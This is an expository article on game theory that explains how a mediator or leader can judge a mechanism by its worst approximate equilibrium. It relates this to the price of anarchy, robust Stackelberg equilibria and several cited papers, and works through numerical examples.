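# The price of anarchy as a mediator's objective: judging a mechanism by its worst equilibrium

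## What are a mediator, an approximate equilibrium and the price of anarchy?

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone. Many games have several equilibria, and some are much better for the group than others. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome the group could reach under central control. It measures how much the group can lose because its members choose for themselves. A mediator is a third party with a stake in the result who can offer the players advice, promises or services but cannot force anyone to act.

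### Games and their equilibria

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions. Suppose two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

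In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her own choice while the others keep theirs. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 4. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, even though the total is only 2, because a player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if she alone switched to A.

These two equilibria are pure, meaning that each player always picks the same action. In a mixed equilibrium the players randomise. If the other player chooses A with probability p, then choosing A earns 2p on average and choosing B earns 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/3, so a player has no reason to change how she randomises. Both players choosing A with probability 1/3 is therefore also an equilibrium. They then fail to match with probability 4/9, and the total payoff averages 4/3, less than in either pure equilibrium.

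In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. When ε = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. A positive ε allows for the fact that real players may overlook a small gain or not think it worth the trouble. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) uses this definition to study a leader who moves first and does not know which equilibrium her followers will reach. The reasons are partly technical. An exact equilibrium may not exist, and where exact equilibria do exist, a tiny change in the leader's move can change the whole set of them.

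The tolerance lets in worse outcomes as well. In the A/B game, let one player toss a fair coin while the other chooses A with probability 1/6. The first could gain 1/4 by always choosing B, and the second could gain 5/12 by always choosing A. That makes it an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 5/12, and its total payoff of 7/6 is below that of every exact equilibrium. (Some authors measure the tolerance as a percentage of a player's cost or payoff. Here it is always an amount.)

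So far the players have randomised independently. In a correlated equilibrium a mediator randomises for them. She draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to obey, given what she has heard and assuming that the others obey too. In symbols, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative action b,

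E[uᵢ(a) | aᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ],

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the others. In the A/B game the mediator could toss a fair coin and recommend A to both players or B to both. Neither would want to disobey, and the total payoff would average 3.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by committing to one fixed action before she hears the recommendation. The same inequality must therefore hold on average over all draws, but not for each recommendation separately. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example that shows the difference. Four players choose among six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on her resource. The mediator picks either the three even resources or the three odd ones, then puts two players on one of them and one player on each of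 the others, with all such assignments equally likely. A player who obeys has an expected cost of 3/2. Committing to any fixed resource in advance also gives an expected cost of 3/2, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to use resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and can move there at a cost of 1.

Every pure Nash equilibrium is also a mixed one, every mixed one is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is also coarse correlated. Allowing a tolerance enlarges each of these sets of equilibria.

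As Roughgarden explains, equilibria in the larger sets are also easier for players to find. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium. Every finite game has a mixed one, but finding it can be computationally intractable. Correlated equilibria are the solutions of a short list of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. When players repeat a game using simple learning rules that do as well in the long run as the best fixed action in hindsight, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. But the worst equilibrium in a larger set may be worse than the worst in a smaller one.

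### What a mediator can do

A mediator's mechanism is the rules, payments, recommendations or information that she fixes before play. It determines the game the players face. A mediator who sends no messages is more often called a "designer". Mediators differ a good deal in what they can fix.

The weakest mediator can only make a public proposal. If she announces "both choose A", players who expect each other to comply will comply. If she announces "one of you A, the other B", each will want to switch. So she can get players to follow any Nash equilibrium but no other outcome, as Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues point out in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*.

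A mediator who can speak to the players privately can also choose among the correlated equilibria. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies a mediator who also collects reports from the players about their private circumstances, then suggests an action to each. She cannot pay or compel them, and they may ignore her altogether. One of the paper's examples is a smartphone app that routes drivers around traffic, which drivers can decline to use or try to mislead. What she can achieve depends partly on whether she can verify the reports. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) likewise finds that different communication rules lead to different sets of equilibria.

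In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an interested party who cannot redesign the game, forbid actions or charge fees. She can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe her. She assumes only that the players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Her promises implement a set of outcomes if, once the payments are added to the payoffs, every combination of undominated strategies lies in that set. They are a k-implementation if she never has to pay more than k in total when the players use undominated strategies.

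Importantly, the definition allows k to be zero. In the paper's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, an agent alone on the slow one earns 4, and sharing a provider halves the payoff. The interested party wants them to choose different providers. She promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then prefers the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and agent 2 prefers the slow one whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the interested party pays nothing.

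For a finite game in which every player has at least two strategies, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to implement a single outcome z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ is player i's original payoff and x runs over her strategies. This is the most each player could gain by deserting z alone, summed over the players. The sum is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, so the outcomes that cost nothing to implement are the Nash equilibria.

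In the A/B game, the mediator would have to pay 1 + 2 = 3 to get one player to choose A and the other B, but she can get both to choose A for free. She promises 2 to any player who chooses A while the other chooses B. Choosing A then earns a player 2 whatever the other does, and choosing B earns at most 1, so both choose A and she pays nothing. Her promise removes the equilibrium at B and the mixed equilibrium.

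A promise of exactly 1 would also meet the definition of a 0-implementation, because A would never do worse than B and would sometimes do better. But both players choosing B would still be a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would still earn 1. To rule out that equilibrium, we have to assume that players avoid a dominated strategy even when it earns them just as much.

The last kind of mediator plays on behalf of those who let her. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 4 each and two who defect earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The mediator offers a contract under which she cooperates for both players if both sign, and defects for the signer if only one does. Against a player who has signed, refusing earns at most 1 and signing earns 4, so both signing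 is an equilibrium. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* also considers a better-informed mediator, who sees what the non-signers do and can choose her moves accordingly. In either version, the payoffs are unchanged and the players' actions still form an outcome of the original game.

This power can greatly improve the outcome. Davis and colleagues describe n jobs that each choose between two machines. The first always delays a job by slightly more than 1. The second delays each job by 1 if all n use it, and by nothing otherwise. The second machine is faster for each job whatever the others do, so all n choose it and the total delay is n. A mediator acting for all of them would send one job, picked at random, to the first machine and the rest to the second, cutting the total to slightly more than 1. If any job opts out, she puts all the others on the second machine, so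 the job that left faces a delay of at least 1.

In both examples, the mediator adds a good equilibrium but doesn't remove the bad one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is still a Nash equilibrium for both players to refuse the contract and defect, because if only one player signs, the mediator defects for her and she still earns 1. Similarly, it is still an equilibrium for all the jobs to ignore the mediator and crowd together.

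### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum. They had in mind the internet, where no authority governs users and providers. Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which they thought assumed some coordination, and they wanted to know how much worse outcomes are without it. They originally called the measure the coordination ratio, but the journal version calls it the price of anarchy (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

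Their simplest case has two jobs of size 1 and two identical links. The optimum puts one job on each link, so the heaviest load is 1. If each job picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing, but half the time they pick the same link and the heaviest load is 2. The expected heaviest load is therefore 3/2, and its ratio to the optimum is also 3/2. They prove that this ratio can never be higher on two identical links, whatever the number and sizes of the jobs.

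The price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's value divided by the optimal value. If the value is a cost, the ratio is at least 1 and a large number is bad. If it is welfare (usually the sum of the payoffs), the ratio is at most 1 and a small number is bad. Some texts invert the welfare ratio so that it too is at least 1, so figures from different texts may not be directly comparable.

The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argue that it suits settings where a protocol proposes a solution and each user can accept it or defect. The protocol's designer would look for the best solution that no user would defect from.

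The two ratios can differ greatly. In one example, k players all need the same connection and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, with the users of a link splitting its cost equally. If everyone uses the more expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched to the cheaper link would use it alone and still pay 1, so everyone stays. The price of anarchy is k and the price of stability is 1.

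That bad equilibrium depends on an exact tie. If the price of the expensive link rose by one per cent, each player would save 0.01 by leaving it. The good equilibrium would then be the only pure Nash equilibrium, and the price of anarchy for pure equilibria would drop from k to 1. Few people would expect behaviour to change so much over a hundredth of a unit. With a tolerance of 0.01 or more, having every player on the expensive link is still an ε-equilibrium, and the worst case stays about the same.

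In the A/B game the optimum is 4. The best equilibrium reaches it, so the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy is 2/4 = 1/2 if only pure equilibria count, and (4/3)/4 = 1/3 if mixed ones count too.

Adding correlated equilibria does not lower it further. Let a be the probability that the mediator recommends A to both players, b the probability that she recommends B to both, and m the probability of a mismatch. The players obey only if m ≤ 4a and m ≤ b. Since a + b + m = 1, these conditions give 5a + b ≥ 1 and a + 2b ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities and multiplying by 2/3 shows that the expected total payoff, 4a + 2b, is at least 4/3. Coarse correlated equilibria do not lower it either, because the two definitions coincide when each player has only two actions. In general, as Fujii notes, moving to a larger set of equilibria can lower the welfare version of the price of anarchy and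 raise the price of stability.

Both ratios describe a fixed game. A mediator who can change the game needs an objective, and the price of anarchy taken literally can mislead her. Suppose she cut the reward for both choosing A from 2 each to 1 each. The optimum would fall to 2, and in the mixed equilibrium each player would choose each action with probability 1/2, for an expected total of 1. The price of anarchy would improve from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the total payoff in the worst equilibrium would be lower than before.

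Looking at payoffs directly avoids that problem, but the mediator must still decide what to maximise. She can change the game but cannot pick the equilibrium. The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the total payoff in the best equilibrium from 2 to 8 and leaves the worst at 2. The promise of 2 in the A/B game leaves the best equilibrium at 4 and raises the worst from 4/3 to 4.

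## How is a mechanism scored by its worst approximate equilibrium?

One way for a mediator to rank her mechanisms is to give each one the score of its worst equilibrium, then look for the mechanism with the highest score. Li and colleagues do this with approximate equilibria, in three steps. For a mechanism m and a tolerance ε > 0, the worst-equilibrium value is

v_ε(m) = inf u₀(m, a), over all ε-equilibria a of the game that m creates,

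where u₀ is the designer's payoff. The robust value at tolerance ε is the highest score that any allowed mechanism reaches or approaches:

V_ε = sup v_ε(m), over all allowed mechanisms m.

The last step lets the tolerance shrink:

V₀ = lim V_ε, as ε falls to 0.

The infimum (inf) is the minimum or, if there is no minimum, the value that the payoffs approach from above. The supremum (sup) is the maximum or, if there is no maximum, the value approached from below. V₀ is a limit, and it need not equal the exact value, which is the best score when ε is set to 0 at the start and only exact equilibria count.

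The A/B game shows what the tolerance does. Let u₀ be the players' total payoff, excluding any money the mediator adds, and suppose she promises t to any player who chooses A while the other chooses B. Any t above 1, like the earlier promise of 2, makes both players choosing A the only exact equilibrium. If only exact equilibria count, t = 1.01 and t = 2 therefore both score 4.

At a tolerance of 0.01, the scores differ widely. With t = 1.01, a player who leaves B while the other stays gains only 0.01, so both choosing B is still an ε-equilibrium and the score is at most 2. With t = 2, each player chooses A with probability √0.99, or about 0.995, in the worst ε-equilibrium, and the score is 3.96.

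### Why use approximate equilibria?

Li and colleagues explain that the sensitivity of exact equilibria to small changes matters in practice because a designer rarely has the optimal mechanism. She usually has an approximation, perhaps from a numerical method, and her payoff can be far from the one she computed.

The same trouble arises if she has the players' payoffs slightly wrong. With t = 1.01 in the A/B game, suppose each player really gets 1.02 instead of 1 when both choose B. Then both choosing B is an exact equilibrium of the real game, though not of her model. A tolerance ε protects her against this if it is at least 2η, where η is the most her model can be off about any player's payoff. A switch that gains nothing in reality can gain at most 2η in the model, because the payoffs before and after the switch may each be off by η. Every exact equilibrium of the real game is therefore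 a 2η-equilibrium of her model, so the score takes it into account.

Games with no exact equilibrium are a particular problem for a worst-case score. The infimum of an empty set is +∞ by convention, so a mechanism with no exact equilibrium would score higher than any mechanism that has one.

Feinstein, Rudloff and Zhang (2020) had already found a way around this problem in *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums*. A game with several equilibria has no single value, so they study the set of payoff vectors (one payoff per player) that its equilibria produce. The raw set uses exact equilibria and may be empty. The relaxed set contains a payoff vector if, for every ε > 0, the vector lies within ε of the payoffs of some ε-equilibrium.

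A one-player example shows the difference. Suppose a player picks a number below 1 and earns that number. No choice is best, so the raw set is empty, but the relaxed set contains only the value 1. Feinstein and colleagues point out that value in one-person control problems has always been defined in the relaxed way, whether or not an optimal choice exists.

For their continuous-time games with bounded payoffs, they prove that the relaxed set is closed and bounded, and that it is non-empty whenever the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. The set is also stable under approximation. If the payoffs and dynamics of a sequence of games converge uniformly to those of a given game, then under mild continuity conditions the ε-equilibria of those games recover the given game's relaxed set, provided that the games converge first and ε shrinks afterwards. This order is needed because ε has to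 stay large enough to cover the remaining error in the model. V₀ applies the same construction to the designer's payoff.

### A tolerance widens the range at both ends

Approximate equilibria lower the worst case but also raise the best one. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (Zhang, 2024) shows both effects in a three-by-three game.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
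| **1** | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The total is highest, at 200, when both players choose 0. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 by switching to another choice. The pure equilibria are (1, 1), with a total of 3, and (2, 2), with a total of 4.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, which is worse than the other two. Neither player ever chooses 0 in an exact equilibrium, since tossing a coin between 1 and 2 earns more whatever the other player does. In the two-by-two game that remains, the column player chooses 1 with probability 3/4, which makes the row player indifferent between 1 and 2, and the row player chooses 1 with probability 1/3, which makes the column player indifferent. The row player's expected payoff is then 3/4 and the column player's is 2/3, for a total of 17/12, or about 1.42.

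At ε = 1, the profile (0, 1) becomes an ε-equilibrium because the row player earns 0 and could gain only 1 by moving to row 1, while the column player already has 102. The same is true of (2, 0). Zhang, who is interested in the best equilibrium, sees this as an improvement, since players willing to give up a dollar each can reach a total of 102 instead of 4. But (2, 1) also becomes an ε-equilibrium, because both players earn 0 there and each could gain only 1 by moving. The totals of the pure equilibria ranged from 3 to 4, and those of the pure 1-equilibria range from 0 to 102. At ε = 2 the optimum also becomes an ε-equilibrium, which raises the top of the range to 200, while the bottom stays at 0, the lowest total in the table.

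Whether players who settle for "good enough" help or hurt the designer depends on which end of the range she looks at. Her score v_ε is the bottom end, which here falls from 17/12 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = 1.

### When does the limit equal the exact value?

As ε falls, each mechanism has fewer ε-equilibria, so its worst one can only improve. Both v_ε(m) and V_ε therefore rise as ε falls, and their limits are suprema. Two suprema can trade places without changing the result:

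V₀ = sup over ε of (sup over m of v_ε(m)) = sup over m of (sup over ε of v_ε(m)) = sup over m of (lim v_ε(m)).

The designer gets the same number whether she optimises at each tolerance and then lets the tolerance shrink, or first finds each mechanism's limiting score and then optimises. This requires no assumption about the game or the set of mechanisms. The remaining question is whether a mechanism's limiting score equals the score of its worst exact equilibrium.

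In a finite game where the designer's payoff is continuous in the players' probabilities, her payoff at the worst ε-equilibrium converges to her payoff at the worst exact equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero. To see why, take a worst ε-equilibrium for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each one is a list of probabilities, and by compactness some subsequence of these lists converges to another such list. The players' expected payoffs also vary continuously with the probabilities, so no player can gain by switching at the limit, which makes it an exact equilibrium. The designer's payoff there is the limit of her scores, so the worst exact equilibrium is no better for her than that limit. It is also no worse, because every exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium. If every allowed mechanism creates a finite game of this kind, V₀ equals the exact value.

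The tolerance is still needed. In the A/B game, promises of 1.01 and 2 both have a limiting score of 4, so taking the limit restores the tie that the tolerance had broken. A promise of 1.01 gets near 4 only once ε is below 0.01, and the closer the promise t is to 1, the smaller ε has to be before the promise works. In a finite game, V₀ gives the designer a target, but to find a mechanism that performs well when players make small mistakes, the designer has to solve the problem with ε above 0. Li and colleagues note that V₀ is not itself the optimum of any problem, and that mechanisms that are nearly optimal for ever smaller tolerances need not converge to a single mechanism.

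Without compactness, the limit and the exact value can be far apart. In an example from the same paper, a leader picks a number m ≥ 0 and two followers then each pick an effort level from 0 upwards, with no maximum. An effort of a counts as s = a/(1 + a), which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. Each follower earns s₁s₂, and the leader earns

4m − m² − 2m·s₁s₂.

If one follower makes any effort, the other always gains by making more, so it has no best level of effort. The only exact equilibrium is therefore for both to make no effort. The leader then earns 4m − m², which is highest at m = 2, so the exact value is 4.

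Suppose instead that both followers make a very large effort, so that s₁ = s₂ = 1 − ε. Each earns (1 − ε)². By working harder, a follower could approach 1 − ε but not exceed it. The possible gain is therefore less than ε, which makes this an ε-equilibrium. The leader's payoff is then close to 4m − m² − 2m = 2m − m², which is never more than 1. Li and colleagues conclude that V₀ is at most 1. In fact, V_ε is exactly 1 for every ε between 0 and 1, because s₁s₂ stays below 1 and a leader who picks m = 1 therefore always earns more than 1. The value drops from 4 to 1 as soon as any tolerance is allowed.

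The exact value is hard to defend here. A leader who relies on it picks m = 2 and ends up with almost nothing if the followers work hard. They have good reason to work hard, since they earn nearly 1 each that way and 0 in the exact equilibrium. The near-equilibria have no exact counterpart only because the followers cannot choose s = 1. If they could, both choosing it would be an exact equilibrium, and the exact value would also be 1.

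### A fixed tolerance or the limit?

In *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022) keep ε fixed and interpret it as a measure of bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for people settling for a good-enough decision. Their leader faces a mean-field game, with infinitely many identical followers, each too small to affect the crowd. She maximises her reward in the ε-equilibrium that is worst for her, which is V_ε in the present notation.

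One example shows how cautious this can make the leader. The followers want to gather in one place, and the leader sets the rewards r₁ and r₂ for gathering in place 1 and place 2. She earns r₂ − r₁ if they all gather in place 1 and r₁ − r₂ if they all gather in place 2. Both outcomes are equilibria. If she could choose between them, she would make the gap between the rewards as large as possible. Since she cannot, any gap exposes her to a loss of the same size, so her best choice is to set r₁ = r₂ and earn nothing.

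A fixed ε is a problem because the score can jump as ε passes some critical level. In another of their examples, the followers are prey that can hide in a shelter or gather in an exposed place. Each gets a payoff of 1 in the shelter and μ − c in the exposed place, where μ is the share of the prey that gather there and c is a small positive number. Hiding is always better, so all the prey hide in the only exact equilibrium. The leader is a predator that hunts in the exposed place and gets a payoff of 1 − μ, because a larger crowd is better at fighting back.

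If each animal goes to the exposed place with probability μ, it loses μ(1 + c − μ) on average compared with hiding. This loss is small when μ is near 0, grows for middling values, and shrinks to c when all the prey are exposed. When c = 0.1 and the tolerance is just below 0.1, at most about a tenth of the prey can be exposed, and the predator's score is about 0.9. At a tolerance of exactly 0.1, all the prey can be exposed, and the score is 0.

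Near such a jump, a tiny error in a leader's model can cause a large loss. Suppose that the tolerance and c are both 0.1, but the predator believes that c is slightly larger. It can also hunt lazily, which yields (1 − μ)/3 + 0.3. In the mistaken model, the worst case is about 0.9 for hunting hard and about 0.6 for hunting lazily, so the predator hunts hard. The true worst cases are 0 for hunting hard and 0.3 for hunting lazily, so the predator's choice lowers its worst case by 0.3, however small the error.

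Guo and colleagues propose being slightly more pessimistic than the true tolerance requires. If the predator solves its mistaken model with a tolerance slightly above 0.1, it again considers the case where the whole herd is exposed, and it chooses the lazier hunt. They prove a general version under the assumption that payoffs and transition probabilities change smoothly enough with the crowd's behaviour. If the leader adds a margin to ε that is large enough relative to her model error, the true score of the action she chooses approaches V_ε as the error and the margin shrink together. This works because V_ε is continuous from the right, so raising the tolerance slightly above its true value lowers V_ε only slightly. V_ε need not be continuous from the left, as the predator's drop from 0.9 to 0 shows.

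Li and colleagues prefer the limit because it does not depend on ε and does not require anyone to be boundedly rational. They also expect the limit to be stable under small changes in the model more often than the score at a fixed tolerance. The limit also does not depend on whether a possible gain of exactly ε counts as tolerable, a detail that decides the predator's score at ε = 0.1.

A fixed tolerance describes mistakes of a definite size, but someone has to choose that size, and a sensible figure may be hard to find even within one game. In Zhang's game, a tolerance of 1 is one per cent of what each player earns at the optimum, but it is the row player's entire payoff at the equilibrium (1, 1). A designer who has evidence about how large a gain people overlook can use it to set a fixed ε. If she only wants to be safe from her own small errors, she can use the limit to see how much she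 can hope for and a small positive ε to help choose the mechanism.

### What changes with only one follower?

A single follower has no coordination problem. He picks a best response, and the usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he breaks ties in the leader's favour. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, instead let him pick any response that gives him a payoff less than δ below his maximum, and the leader plans for whichever of these is worst for her. Her best strategy under this assumption, together with that worst response, is a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. The definition covers losses that come from the follower's carelessness, his misreading of the leader's strategy, or her misjudgement of his payoffs.

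Gan and colleagues prove that under their definition, which tolerates only losses of less than δ, a robust equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions, for every δ > 0. One of the paper's examples shows why the inequality is strict. The leader's best action gives her a payoff of 1 if the follower responds optimally and 0 if he picks an alternative that lowers his own payoff by exactly δ. She can raise his loss from the alternative above δ by mixing in a little of another action, but this lowers her own payoff. If losses of exactly δ were tolerated, she would want to mix in as little as possible but more than nothing, so no strategy would be best. Under the strict inequality, the alternative is already ruled out and she doesn't need to mix.

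The leader's value never rises as the follower's tolerance δ grows. It lies between the strong Stackelberg value and the amount she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. How fast it falls depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for him than every alternative by at least Δ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong Stackelberg value. For example, with a gap of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

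The proof constructs a strategy for the leader. Let j be the response she wants from the follower. With probability δ/Δ she plays the strategy that makes j better for the follower than every other response by Δ, and otherwise she plays her strong Stackelberg strategy. On average, j is then better than every alternative by at least δ, so it is the only response the follower will consider, and the change lowers her value by at most δ/Δ. If Δ is positive, her value therefore approaches the strong Stackelberg value as δ falls to 0. Her value changes gradually with δ while δ is below Δ, but it can jump once δ reaches Δ or more. If Δ is 0, the limit as δ falls to 0 may be less than the strong Stackelberg value.

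A leader still has to plan for the right tolerance of suboptimal responses. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the follower responds slightly suboptimally, and the robust strategy does better than the strong Stackelberg strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. It does better by at least that much than the strategy that guards against every possible response.

With one follower and a positive gap, optimism and pessimism lead to the same value in the limit, because a slight change of strategy can break a tie. But several followers can be stuck in a bad equilibrium that doesn't depend on a tie. In the original A/B game, when both players choose B, one who switches alone loses 1, so both choosing B remains an approximate equilibrium at every tolerance. To remove it, the mediator has to change that player's payoff by at least 1.

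### Is maximising the value the same as maximising the ratio?

If the optimum is the same positive number for every mechanism, the mechanism with the best worst-equilibrium value also has the best price of anarchy, because dividing by the optimum only changes the scale. If the mechanism affects the optimum, the two measures can give different rankings. In the A/B game, for example, the mediator improved the ratio but lowered the worst total by cutting the reward for both players choosing A.

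Zhang avoids this by keeping the benchmark fixed. His measure of efficiency divides the players' payoff by the optimum of the original game and leaves out any money the mediator adds. In the three-by-three game, the best equilibrium has an efficiency of 4/200, or 2 per cent. If the mediator pays each player 2 when both choose 0, that profile becomes an equilibrium and the efficiency of the best equilibrium rises to 100 per cent.

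All three of the old equilibria survive the payment, so the worst total is still 17/12, or about 0.71 per cent of the benchmark of 200. If the mediator added her payments to the benchmark, it would rise to 204 and the ratio would fall to 0.69 per cent, even though no equilibrium had become worse.

A designer who must choose rules before she knows which game people will play has no fixed benchmark. Suppose there are two possible games, with optimal totals of 10 and 1,000. Under the first rule their worst equilibria give 9 and 300, and under the second they give 6 and 600. The first rule has the higher minimum value, 9 against 6, but this comparison depends entirely on the game with the smaller stakes. Dividing each value by its game's optimum gives both games equal weight and favours the second rule, which always secures 60 per cent of the optimum, while the first may secure only 30. The ratio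 therefore suits a designer who wants one guarantee for games of any size.

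## What kind of max-min problem does the designer face?

The designer judges each mechanism by its worst approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, and picks the mechanism for which that worst case is best. The problem resembles a zero-sum game in which she picks a mechanism and an imagined adversary then picks the players' actions to give her the worst outcome, except that the adversary may only pick combinations of actions that form an ε-equilibrium.

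The mechanism itself decides which combinations those are, whereas in most worst-case planning the range of bad events is fixed. An engineer who strengthens a bridge against high winds, for example, doesn't change the wind. In the A/B game, the promise of 2 doesn't change the total payoff of any outcome, because u₀ excludes the mediator's money. It helps only by removing bad outcomes from those the adversary can choose.

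Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, study this feature with one follower and describe it as decision-dependent uncertainty. In their example, a leader wants to choose the smallest number x ≥ 0 for which the follower chooses at least 1 − x/10. The follower wants the largest number he can get, up to 1 + x/10. If he always optimises, x = 0 is enough. If he may fall short of his best by 0.1, then at x = 0 the adversary can make him choose 0.9, which is below the required 1. Raising x raises the adversary's whole range, whose lowest number is 0.9 + x/10, and also lowers the requirement. The lowest number reaches the requirement at x = 0.5, so this is the leader's best choice.

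### Three standards

A designer could score a mechanism by its worst outcome over all play, by its worst equilibrium, or by its best equilibrium. If the mechanism has an equilibrium, each score is at least as high as the one before it, because the set of all play includes the equilibria. In the original A/B game, the scores are 0, 4/3 and 4.

The worst outcome over all play is 0 whatever the mediator promises, since one player can always choose A and the other B. A mediator who used that standard would have no reason to promise anything. This standard is the extreme case of judging a mechanism by its worst ε-equilibrium. The most anyone can gain by switching in the original game is 2, so every combination of actions is an ε-equilibrium once ε is at least 2.

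Much of the literature either uses the best equilibrium or assumes there is only one. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) design learning algorithms for a leader, assuming that her followers settle on the equilibrium she likes best. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) assumes that the followers' game is strongly monotone, a condition on their costs that leaves only one equilibrium.

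Li and colleagues show how optimism can hurt a leader. In their example, the leader chooses 0 or 1, and then two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers earn nothing if they choose differently. If they match, they earn equal amounts, and the leader loses their combined earnings.

| Leader's choice | Leader's payoff if both followers choose 0 | Leader's payoff if both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −4 | −6 |
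| **1** | −2 | −200 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, whatever the leader does. An optimistic leader compares the best equilibria, −4 and −2, so she chooses 1 and expects −2. But the followers would then earn 1 each by both choosing 0 and 100 each by both choosing 1, so she will probably end up with −200. A robust leader compares the worst equilibria, −6 and −200, so she chooses 0 and gets at least −6. Counting mixed equilibria changes only the payoff the optimist expects, to about −1.98. In this example the worst equilibrium is also the worst play for the leader, because she does best when the followers don't match and earn nothing.

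A leader who assumes the followers will play the equilibrium she prefers can lose an unlimited amount. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) constructs a game in which the leader plays her second action with probability ρ. One equilibrium exists for every ρ and gives her a payoff of 1 + ρ(μ − 1), where μ is a number above 1. Another exists only at ρ = 1/2 and gives her 2μ. With μ = 100, the optimistic leader sets ρ = 1/2 and hopes for 200. If the followers play the other equilibrium, or if her ρ is slightly off 1/2, she gets about 50.5. A leader who maximizes her worst-case payoff sets ρ = 1 and gets 100.

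### A best mechanism may not exist

In a finite zero-sum game, the leader always has a best mixed strategy. Her opponent has the same actions available whatever she does, so her guaranteed payoff is the minimum of a fixed, finite set of linear functions of her probabilities. This minimum is continuous and attains a maximum. When the opponent's options are equilibria, a small change in the leader's choice can create a new one, so her guaranteed payoff can jump.

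Another game from Coniglio and colleagues shows how. The followers use only pure strategies. If the leader plays her second action with probability ρ, the followers' payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 2, 2 |
| **Down** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |

The leader gets 5 + 5ρ from (Up, Right), 1 from (Down, Left) and 0 otherwise. (Up, Right) is always an equilibrium. At (Down, Left), a follower who switches alone gets 1 − ρ instead of 1/2, so this is an equilibrium only when ρ is at least 1/2. The leader's worst-equilibrium payoff therefore rises towards 7.5 as ρ approaches 1/2 from below, then drops to 1 at ρ = 1/2. The supremum is 7.5, but no strategy attains it.

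With a tolerance of ε, (Down, Left) is an ε-equilibrium once ρ reaches 1/2 − ε, so the supremum falls to 7.5 − 5ε, and the leader still can't reach it. If a gain of exactly ε no longer counted as tolerable, she could reach it by setting ρ = 1/2 − ε, which is the same repair that Gan and colleagues made for a single follower. In practice she can settle for slightly less. Coniglio and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the supremum and, where no strategy attains it, finds one within any chosen α of it. But a strategy that is nearly optimal against exact equilibria may still be unsafe. With α = 0.01, the leader sets ρ = 0.498 and avoids the bad outcome only if the followers notice a gain of 0.002.

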